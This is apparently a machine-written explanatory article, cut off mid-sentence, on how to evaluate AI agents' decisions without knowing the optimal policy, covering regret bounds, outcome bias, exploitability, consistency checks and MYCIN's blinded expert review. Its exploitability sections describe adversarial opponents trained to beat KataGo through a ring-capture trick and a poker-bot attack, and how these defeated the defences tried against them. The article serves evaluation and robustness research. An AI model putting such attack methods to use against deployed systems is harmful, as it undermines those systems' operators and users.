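# Judging an AI Agent's Decisions When the Best Decision Is Unknown: Expert Review, Human Comparison and Tests Under Changed Conditions

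## Why good decisions are hard to recognise

An AI agent is a computer system that observes part of the world and chooses actions in it. It may recommend medical treatments, play a game, steer a robot or a car, or operate software for a person. In many tasks nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers cannot mark an agent's decisions as they would a school test. A physician may find a recommended treatment reasonable, and the patient may recover, but neither shows that it was the best treatment available. Researchers therefore judge agents by indirect evidence. They take much of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

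### A treatment adviser and its score

Suppose a program advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every few hours it receives a patient's blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results, and it recommends drugs and fluids. The program is the agent, and its policy is the rule, learned or written, by which it picks an action in each situation. The reward is a number used to score what happens. The designers might set it at 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and at 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over the whole course of treatment (many formulas give later rewards less weight), and the expected return is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In this example, the expected return is the patient's probability of surviving 90 days.

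Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Regret is the shortfall from it. If $J(\pi)$ stands for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy, then

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi).$$

If the best possible policy would save 85 of every 100 such patients and the adviser saves 80, the adviser's regret is 0.05 per patient. The hospital can count the 80 patients saved, but it can't calculate the regret because nobody knows how many the best policy would have saved.

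An evaluator can learn which of two advisers is better without learning how far either falls short of the best. Subtracting one adviser's regret from the other's cancels the optimal policy's return and leaves the difference between their expected returns. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a more general form of regret that replaces the optimal policy with a baseline policy. When the baseline is a known decision-maker, such as a person, a simple rule or an older system, it is called a reference policy. But measuring a policy's expected return directly means letting it act. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that this is an obstacle in medicine, because nobody wishes to experiment on patients without prior evidence that the new treatment strategy may be better than current practice.

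### Why the optimal policy is usually unknown

The plainest reason is the number of possible situations. If the adviser sorts each of 20 measurements into five levels, it can distinguish $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, kinds of patient, and any hospital's records cover only a tiny fraction of them. Exact methods for finding an optimal policy need a list of situations short enough to store and the probability of moving from each situation to the next. In medicine, those probabilities are unknown. Even in backgammon, where the rules and dice determine them, there are around $10^{20}$ positions, and a computer that handled a billion positions a second would need some 3,000 years to visit each of them once.

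The adviser also never observes the patient's condition directly. Two people with identical readings may carry different bacteria and need different drugs. An optimal policy would have to work from a belief state, which is a probability for every condition the patient might be in, and update it after each reading. Murphy calls this computation "wildly intractable" even with a complete and correct model of the disease.

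Faster computers would help with size and, given a good model, with hidden information. They would not help with a reward that only partly captures what people want, because an agent can be optimal for that reward and still make bad decisions. Survival after 90 days leaves out pain, disability and cost. Other measures have their own defects. Zhao (2026) describes several in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*: rewarding short stays can encourage premature discharge, and a score for adherence may not reflect whether the treatment does any good. Designers can combine several measures, but they must then weight them, which requires judgements about severity and timing on which reasonable people differ. Zhao recommends varying the reward as a main part of any analysis. If small changes in the reward produce quite different policies, the study has found a fault in the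 specification rather than a best policy.

### A good decision and a good outcome

With no optimal policy to compare against, the tempting substitute is to look at what happened. For a single decision this is a poor guide. Suppose that treatment A succeeds 55% of the time and treatment B 50%, and that these odds are all anyone can know in advance. A is the better decision, and choosing B costs 0.05 successes per patient in regret. Now give A to one patient and B to another, similar patient, with independent results:

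| Result of the pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.55 × 0.50 | 27.5% |
| Only A succeeds | 0.55 × 0.50 | 27.5% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.50 × 0.45 | 22.5% |
| Both fail | 0.45 × 0.50 | 22.5% |

An observer who judged by the result would prefer the worse treatment, B, in more than one trial in five, and would see a tie in half of all trials. Repetition helps only slowly. After 100 such pairs, B would still be ahead with a probability of about 22%, because most of the ties have disappeared but the luck has not yet averaged out. After 1,000 pairs, the probability falls to about 1%. Outcomes are therefore informative about a policy only in large numbers.

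The quality of a decision depends on the information, the options and the odds at the time it is made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions on that basis. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked for ratings from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across 140 matched pairs of ratings, the students rated the decision higher when it succeeded in 44.3% of pairs, higher when it failed in 9.3%, and the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated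 their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online and also found that outcomes affected their ratings.

Baron and Hershey's conclusion still allows evaluators to consider outcomes. A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things that the evaluator does not, and a series of results can correct a mistaken estimate of the odds. The bias is letting the result affect the judgement when the evaluator already has all the information the decision-maker had. This is often the case with an AI agent, since its operators can record every input it received.

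Tests of software agents show the same gap between decision and result. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored agents both on whether they finished a task and on how they went about it. One agent earned a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, because it spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it found the answer by chance. The two scores were moderately correlated (0.466). *AgentLens* (2026) found similar "lucky passes" among programming agents. It also found that roughly half of the failed attempts followed a reasonable strategy and went wrong at one point. Both results depend on someone's idea of what a good process looks like, so they show that the quality of the process and the result can differ, but do not prove which attempts were sound.

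Luck can also mislead an agent that keeps notes for later use. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) built 256 artificial worlds, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool for a recurring task. The study chose which attempts succeeded or failed, then had language models write lessons from the results. After a lucky success with the worse tool, writing a lesson had almost no measurable effect beyond that of the result alone. After an unlucky failure, adding three sentences about decision quality to the lesson-writing instruction made a fresh session less likely to pick the worse tool, which it then did 7.5% of the time.

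*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports an attempt to list the correct choices for an experiment in advance, so that an agent could be marked against them, and concludes that no credible list was feasible. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example that shows why. A programming agent tries changes on a live system and keeps or reverts each one. Whether it was correct to keep a change depends on the change's effect on the whole distribution of results, such as user engagement and crashes. Every decision has a correct answer, but no one can observe it because an experiment yields only a sample from that distribution.

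### Four meanings of "sensible"

This problem arose early in medical computing. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, written by its developers, considers a case in which MYCIN recommends drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory later finds a fifth, which no expert had expected. The developers saw no clear sense in which the program had been wrong. The patient's outcome could not settle the question either, because some patients die under the best available care and a few improve on the wrong drug. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

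A decision can be called sensible if qualified people who have the same information find it acceptable. This is a looser standard than optimality, and since experts often disagree, even an excellent adviser will not win everyone's approval. An agent can also be called sensible if it does at least as well as a competent person on the same task, if it changes its decision only when something relevant changes, or if it stays safe when conditions change. People tend to confuse these meanings, but an agent can satisfy one and fail another.

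Expert approval does not guarantee consistency. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* gave three AI models dental X-rays with and without a mention of the patient's demographic group. Adding the mention changed the treatment plan in 2.0% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.0% for GPT-5.4. A dentist who reviewed one plan at a time might well approve both versions, with no way to notice that they differed. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Randomness is much less likely to explain the results of Omar and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's sociodemographic details but not the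 clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for patients labelled as members of some sexual and gender minorities than for other groups, and the study's patterns held across all nine models.

An agent that outperforms people can still be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, and it rates each position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) rotated and mirrored 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which under the rules cannot change who is winning. Leela's rating moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them, or about 1,200 positions. At least one of the ratings must be wrong each time, which even a beginner could spot. Such errors were rarer on 400,000 positions from a database of games, where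 swapping the two sides' pieces produced a gap of that size in only 0.01%.

A program that plays Go better than people in ordinary games can still lose to an unusual opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays at a superhuman level. The opponent won more than 97% of their games, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, using a method simple enough for human experts to copy. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had extra training against the attack.

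Consistency and safety are also insufficient on their own. An adviser that prescribed the same antibiotic to every patient would be perfectly consistent, but no expert would accept it. One that referred every patient to a physician might stay safe under almost any conditions, but it would be much less useful than a competent doctor.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it now operates in. New patients, staff shortages or different equipment can cause it. The agent can also cause it because, as Zhao points out, a policy that departs from past practice leads patients into states that the old records barely cover.

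Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as conditions worsen, and failures stay limited and safe. A well-designed adviser might become less useful when it receives readings unlike any in its training and hand the case to a physician, whereas a badly designed one would recommend a dangerous dose as confidently as before. Handing over the case is an example of a fallback, a safe default for situations the agent cannot handle well.

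Each of these meanings calls for different evidence. Mathematical bounds limit an agent's regret in some problems, and consistency checks expose errors without an answer key. Blinded review, in which experts rate decisions without knowing who or what made them, measures acceptability. A human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same task, allows comparison with competent practice. Evaluators can test safety under shift by deliberately changing the environment. Records of past decisions and observation of systems in use come closest to measuring expected return, provided the evaluator can separate the effect of the agent's choices from everything else that affected the result.

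## What mathematics can show without the best policy

An evaluator who cannot find the optimal policy can often still set lower and upper bounds on its expected return. Any policy that someone has run provides a lower bound, because the optimal policy does at least as well as every other. An easier version of the same problem provides an upper bound.

### Bounds on regret

Take an agent that plans a day's deliveries while orders are still coming in. The problem would be easier with perfect foresight, meaning a full list of the day's orders in advance. A planner with the list can do no worse than one without it, since it could always ignore the list. Planning also becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, which a computer can often solve. If $J_{\text{easy}}$ is the best expected return in the easier version and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, then

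$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le J(\pi^*) \le J_{\text{easy}}.$$

Subtracting the agent's own expected return $J(\pi)$ gives limits on its regret:

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \text{regret}(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{easy}} - J(\pi).$$

Suppose the agent averages 82 points, the best human dispatcher averages 75, and the planner with perfect foresight averages 100. The best policy must average between 82 and 100, so the agent's regret is at most 100 − 82 = 18 points. The human score doesn't affect this range because it is lower than the agent's. If the agent had averaged only 70, the evaluator would know from the human score that a better policy existed, and the agent's regret would be between 5 and 30 points.

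These limits apply to true averages, but a trial only estimates them. If the agent's average of 82 could be off by 2 points either way, we can safely say only that its regret is at most 20.

A more serious weakness is that the ceiling can be far too high. If the two treatments that succeed 55% and 50% of the time have independent results in the same patient, both fail in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of patients. A physician who could foresee which treatment would work would therefore succeed in 77.5%. Without foresight, the best policy is to prescribe the better treatment every time, which succeeds in 55%. That policy has no regret, yet the bound establishes only that its regret is at most 22.5 percentage points. More data will not close this gap, because it is the value of information that nobody has. The evaluator can only look for a version of the problem that reveals less about the future, such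 as tomorrow's laboratory result but not the patient's outcome. A small gap between the agent and the ceiling is therefore strong evidence of near-optimal decisions, but a large gap may mean either that the agent decides poorly or that the ceiling is too high.

### Adding up the loss from each decision

A bound on total regret does not show which decisions caused it. The performance-difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, splits the gap between two policies into losses from single decisions. Let $Q_t^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ at step $t$ and letting the reference policy make every decision after that. For a task with $H$ decisions,

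$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[ Q_t^{\text{ref}}\big(s_t, \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big) - Q_t^{\text{ref}}\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big) \Big].$$

In words, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, averaged over the situations that the agent itself reaches. We can see why by letting the agent make the first few decisions and the reference policy make the rest. The expected return is the reference policy's if the agent makes none of the decisions, and the agent's own if it makes all of them. As the agent takes over one more decision at a time, the expected return moves from the first value to the second. Each step changes it by the average loss from the added decision, in the situations that the agent's earlier decisions led to.

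When the reference policy is optimal, the left-hand side is the agent's regret, but an evaluator cannot compute the terms on the right because they depend on the unknown optimal policy. If the reference policy is known and a good simulator is available, the evaluator can estimate those terms by trying the agent's action and the reference policy's action from the same situation, then following the reference policy to the end.

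The lemma shows why the rate of disagreement with an expert does not measure loss. Suppose two agents each make 100 decisions. The first departs from the expert 20 times and loses 0.01 points each time, or 0.2 points in all. The second departs only once but loses 5 points. Ranking the agents by disagreement rate would put the second ahead, at 1% against 20%, even though it loses more.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the lemma and derives a worst-case limit from it. The loss is at most $H\epsilon\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the disagreement rate in the agent's own situations and $\Delta$ is the largest loss a single departure can cause. If $\Delta$ is 5 points in the example, the limit is 100 points for the agent that lost 0.2 and 5 points for the agent that lost 5. Both limits are correct, but the 100-point limit is too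 far above the actual loss to be informative.

The experiment used ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The teacher was a hand-written script that read the exact positions of enemies. The agent was a small neural network that read a short text description of the scene and learned to imitate the teacher from 300 of the teacher's games. While ammunition remained, the agent chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in situations from the teacher's games but 88.8% of the time in situations from its own games, where its error rate was about seven times as high. The agent's mistakes may have led it into scenes that the teacher would never have reached. When an enemy was in view and ammunition remained, nearly half of the descriptions in the agent's own games were absent from its training data, compared with 8% in new games by the teacher. An evaluator who tested the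 agent only on the teacher's situations would have missed most of its errors.

In a later test on 100 new games, Shin and colleagues imposed the same delays on the teacher and the agent, so that only the quality of their decisions differed. The agent disagreed with the teacher in 22.7% of its decisions, and its hit rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. A version that had also trained on situations from the agent's own play, labelled with the teacher's choices, disagreed in 14.9% of decisions and had a hit rate 2.8 points below the teacher's. Although less disagreement went with a smaller loss on average, the two were barely related from game to game, with a correlation of 0.24 for the original agent and 0.19 and 0.06 for two retrained versions. One likely reason is that some disagreements do more harm than others. Another is luck, since a player has only 26 bullets per game. The lemma also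 applies to returns that add up over time, such as the number of hits, and only loosely to a hit rate.

Disagreeing with the teacher can even improve an agent's score. In another scene, which rewarded progress along a corridor, the teacher ran forward and never fired, and the agent outscored it by 4.6 points (95% interval 0.1 to 10.2). Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, trained networks to imitate two strong programs for a card game and likewise found that closer imitation did not translate directly into stronger play.

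### Exploitability

Games offer another way to expose a bad policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy guarantees a certain average result against every possible opponent. This is the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how far its result falls below that value when it meets the opponent best suited to beat it. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average winnings of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $v$ is the value of the game, then

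$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A player who picks rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, loses on average 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper. The same player breaks even against someone who chooses at random and beats someone who always plays scissors, so good results against ordinary opponents could hide the flaw.

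In a large game nobody can compute the strongest opponent, but any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability. If a crude opponent wins 3 points per game, the strongest one wins at least 3. An opponent that fails to beat the policy gives no upper bound, because another opponent might still beat it.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an attack for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Their attacker could query the program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, it updated the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then chose the bet with the highest expected winnings, on the crude assumption that nobody would raise again.

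Researchers tested four poker programs from an annual computer competition, including the second- and third-placed entrants of 2016. An attacker's winnings against them showed, with 97.5% confidence, that every program could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). A program that folded every hand immediately would lose 0.75, less than a quarter as much. The matches between the top three entrants had not revealed this weakness, as all of them ended with margins under 0.024 big blinds per hand. The least exploitable of the four programs had also lost to one of the other three in the competition.

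A failed attack proves little about how well a program can withstand other attacks. Against a fifth program, Lisý and Bowling's attacker lost by 0.536 big blinds per hand when limited to a few bet sizes, but won by 2.403 when it could choose from 56.

Recent studies train a neural network to act as the attacker. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for an agent playing three-player Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The attackers won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. This suggests that training made the agent harder to exploit, although a better attacker might still win more.

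Rubin applied the method to Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, picks its moves without looking ahead. Rubin's agent searches through possible plans for the turn, and two of its settings won 50.5% and 56.6% of games against ByteRL. After long training, attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but 61.9% and 69.3% against versions of the searching agent. The matches and the attacks used somewhat different settings, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they show that programs of nearly equal strength in direct play can differ widely in how often they lose to an attacker trained to beat them.

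None of these studies involved programs known to beat the best human players. The Go program KataGo beats them, but its losses to an opponent specially trained by Wang and colleagues show that it is highly exploitable. An optimal player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anyone, counting a draw as half a win. A 97% loss rate would therefore put KataGo at least 47 percentage points below what an optimal player can guarantee.

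Even human amateurs beat this opponent, which wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture. Searching more positions per move helped only partly. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

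Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A different attacker found a new trick that did not involve rings and won 91% of games against an earlier version, which was using less search.
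- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games against the final version (at 512 positions per move), with less than 5% of the computing effort that had gone into that version.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. It also lost to ring attacks.

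Another redesign, reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), had more success. It combined two network designs and cut the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But KataGo's retrained versions had also resisted the attacker they trained against, then lost to new ones, so a convincing test would use an attacker trained specifically against the new network.

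Beating people therefore does not show that a program plays close to optimally. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found this weakness before their program did. Human opponents try only a small part of what the rules allow, and a program can make large errors in the rest.

Exploitability measures performance against the worst possible opponent, so it is not a good general measure of quality. A player loses nothing by being exploitable if it never meets an opponent who specializes in exploiting it, and a delivery planner or a treatment adviser usually has no opponent at all. Exploitability matters most where other people can study an agent and profit from its mistakes. The human expert's wins show that they may not need much computing power to do so.

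### Consistency without an answer key

Training an attacker requires a game with a winner. A consistency check needs only a rule about how correct answers must relate to each other. In the framework of Fluri and colleagues, the evaluator picks a relation $P$ between several inputs that guarantees a relation $Q$ between the correct outputs, even though the correct outputs are unknown. A model $f$ is consistent if

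$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\big).$$

If two ratings that should match, such as those for the rotated chessboards described earlier, differ by 0.25, at least one of them is wrong by 0.125 or more, whatever the correct rating is. Another check uses forced moves. A player with only one legal move cannot affect the result by making it, so the rating should stay the same. Leela Chess Zero's rating shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 such tests. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that let White force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% before the move to 0% after it.

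The same method works for forecasts before the outcome is known. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to predict quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Its forecasts seriously broke that rule for 16% of questions. They also tested whether its forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, and found serious violations in 58.8% of cases. In a legal test, an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, it refused bail but granted it to an otherwise identical person with a worse criminal record. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the same checks can be applied to any model.

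A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or whether the error would change a decision. A model can misjudge a position and still choose the best move. Passing a check proves less, because a model that gave every event a probability of 50% would pass the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. Success on one check also doesn't guarantee success on others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but inconsistency between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

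Random tests can also miss rare errors. In chess, a search that evolved positions to provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

### Discrimination and consistency combined

Consistency alone is not enough, as the adviser with a single antibiotic showed. Psychologists met this difficulty when they tried to identify human experts in fields without correct answers, and *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes a measure that deals with it. An expert should respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to similar ones (consistency). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is a ratio:

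$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\dfrac{r}{k-1}\sum_{i}(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{k(r-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}.$$

Here a judge rates each of $k$ cases $r$ times, $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th rating of case $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average rating of case $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all ratings. The numerator grows as the judge's average ratings differ more between cases, and the denominator grows as the judge's repeated ratings of the same case differ more.

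Suppose that three physicians each rate the same three patients twice, from 0 (no danger) to 100 (extreme danger), without recognising the repeats:

| | Low-risk patient | Medium-risk patient | High-risk patient | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 20, 30 | 45, 55 | 70, 80 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |
| Physician B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
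| Physician C | 70, 80 | 45, 55 | 20, 30 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |

Physician A's averages are 25, 50 and 75, so discrimination is (2/2) × (625 + 0 + 625) = 1,250. Each rating lies 5 points from its patient's average, so inconsistency is (6 × 25)/3 = 50. Physician B's ratings differ less between patients and vary more for the same patient, and random numbers could easily produce B's score.

Physician C scores exactly as well as A despite ranking the patients backwards. The main objection to the index is that a judge can score well while being consistently wrong, as would also happen if the judge rated danger by an irrelevant detail such as the patient's height. The index can therefore identify a poor judge but cannot confirm that a judge is good. It did distinguish experts from non-experts in two studies, which suggests that people who do such work rarely get the ranking consistently backwards.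 An evaluator cannot assume the same of an AI agent, which may have learned to rely on an irrelevant detail in its training data.

Many programs always give the same answer to the same input, so their inconsistency is zero and the ratio has no finite value. To avoid this, the evaluator can replace exact repeats with cases that differ only in details that should not matter, such as the wording of a patient's notes. The denominator then measures how much those details affect the agent's decisions.

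## Blinded expert review: how it works and how far experts agree

An evaluator can ask people who make similar decisions for a living whether a decision is sensible, but this is hard to do well. The developers of MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, ran three studies in the 1970s before they had a result they could interpret.

### Two studies with nothing to compare

In the first study, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood. Each specialist ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. They judged whether MYCIN was right about the need for treatment, the bacteria responsible and the choice of drugs. Their overall approval rate was just under 75%.

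MYCIN fell short of its developers' target, which was for a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the developers didn't know what rating was achievable, because nobody had rated human specialists in the same way. The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer, and they seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. All five worked where the program was developed, so their approval might have reflected local prescribing habits.

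For the second study, the developers recruited ten specialists, five of them from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts. These reviewers also knew the advice came from a computer, and one objected that a computer could not sense how sick a patient was. Some took more than a year to return their forms. The developers had improved MYCIN considerably since the first study, yet approval was again about 75%.

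MYCIN may have given poor advice in a quarter of cases, or the specialists may have marked it down for being a computer. Specialists may also disagree so often that nobody could score much higher than 75%, which would make that an excellent result. An approval rating for the program alone could not separate these explanations.

### The meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe a third study, in which researchers hid the program's advice among prescriptions by people. The study concerned meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient's condition before treatment, and MYCIN received only the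 information in that summary.

Eight people at Stanford received the same summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow in the field, a resident (a physician still in training) and a medical student. They could consult textbooks and had no time limit. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions per patient. All the prescribers had to choose before a laboratory had identified the cause.

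Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. To keep the review blinded, the researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and they did not tell the raters that one prescriber was a computer program. The form asked raters to write down their own treatment for each patient, then to place each of the ten prescriptions in one of three categories:

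- **Equivalent:** the same as the rater's own choice or interchangeable with it, such as one of two very similar drugs.
- **Acceptable alternative:** not what the rater chose, but a treatment the rater would accept.
- **Not acceptable:** for example, ordinary antibiotics for a patient who the rater believed had tuberculosis.

Eight raters each assessed ten prescriptions for each of ten patients, giving 800 ratings. Yu and colleagues counted both "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" as acceptable. A prescriber's acceptability rating is the share of ratings of that prescriber's decisions that were acceptable.

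| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Acceptability rating | Cases approved by most raters (of 10) | Cases with a missed pathogen (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
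| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. A majority of raters approved MYCIN's advice in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 for the faculty. The developers' target of 90% was far above what Stanford's specialists achieved, at least in cases this difficult.

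Comparing people with different levels of training also tests the raters. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, we would have reason to doubt that the raters could recognise good treatment. Ratings generally rose with training, from 30% for the student to 45% for the resident and an average of 55.5% for the faculty, although one faculty specialist scored slightly below the resident.

In the blinded study, a majority of raters approved MYCIN's advice in 70% of cases, compared with about 75% in the earlier, unblinded studies. This gives no sign that prejudice against computers had lowered the earlier ratings much, but the comparison is weak because the studies used different infections, patients and raters.

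### Checking for missed pathogens

Yu and colleagues also compared each prescription with the organism that doctors eventually identified. A prescription failed if it would not have worked against a treatable pathogen. Seven prescriptions failed, three of them the student's. MYCIN, the hospital's physicians and three of the faculty had no failures.

This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it gives a different ranking. Faculty 1 had the best rating of any human prescriber but missed a pathogen, while Faculty 5 had the worst rating among the specialists and missed none. But the check does not penalise excessive treatment, so a physician could pass by prescribing every plausible drug. The hospital's physicians prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. Expert raters can take into account the side effects and further infections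 that extra drugs can cause.

The reverse happened in the three cases where at least half of the raters rejected MYCIN's prescription. Each time, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, which would have worked against the organism responsible. The raters objected mostly because they wanted a combination of two drugs until the laboratory had identified the cause.

### What ten cases cannot show

MYCIN received the highest rating of the ten prescribers, with 52 of its 80 ratings acceptable, compared with 50 of 80 for the best faculty specialist, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Even if all 160 ratings were independent, chance would typically shift that gap by about 7.6 points in either direction, so the study doesn't show which of the two gave better advice. The gap between MYCIN and the student, who received 24 acceptable ratings, is much harder to attribute to chance.

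The ratings are also not independent, because they concern only ten patients. Yu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the raters considered all the prescribers equally good (p < 0.01). The form of their test implies that it compared 80 scores, one for each pairing of a prescriber with a rater. The result therefore suggests that other raters would also have found differences, but it provides little evidence that the same differences would appear with other patients. One patient can greatly affect the results in so small a sample. For example, a single case of tuberculous meningitis accounted for five of the seven missed pathogens.

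MYCIN's record of missing no pathogens is similarly weak evidence. A prescriber who missed the pathogen in 26% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in ten cases, so the study cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult and varied cases because a run of ordinary admissions might not have tested the prescribers fully. This made the comparison more demanding, so 65% is not an estimate of how often experts would approve MYCIN's advice in daily practice. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases. The study also could not measure any effect on patients, because the hospital had already treated them. The results support the modest conclusion that MYCIN's written advice on difficult cases was comparable to that of specialists.

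### How far the experts agreed

The eight raters often disagreed. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, between three and five raters found the treatment acceptable, so neither view had a two-thirds majority.

Another way to measure agreement is to compare raters in pairs. Eight raters form 28 pairs. If six accept a prescription and two reject it, 15 pairs agree that it is acceptable and one pair agrees that it is not, so 16 of 28 pairs agree, or 57%. Over all 100 prescriptions, an average of 59.1% of pairs agreed, so two specialists disagreed about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten.

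Some of this agreement would arise by chance. The acceptable ratings in the table add up to 428 of 800, or 53.5%. If two raters accepted prescriptions at random at that rate, they would both accept or both reject with probability

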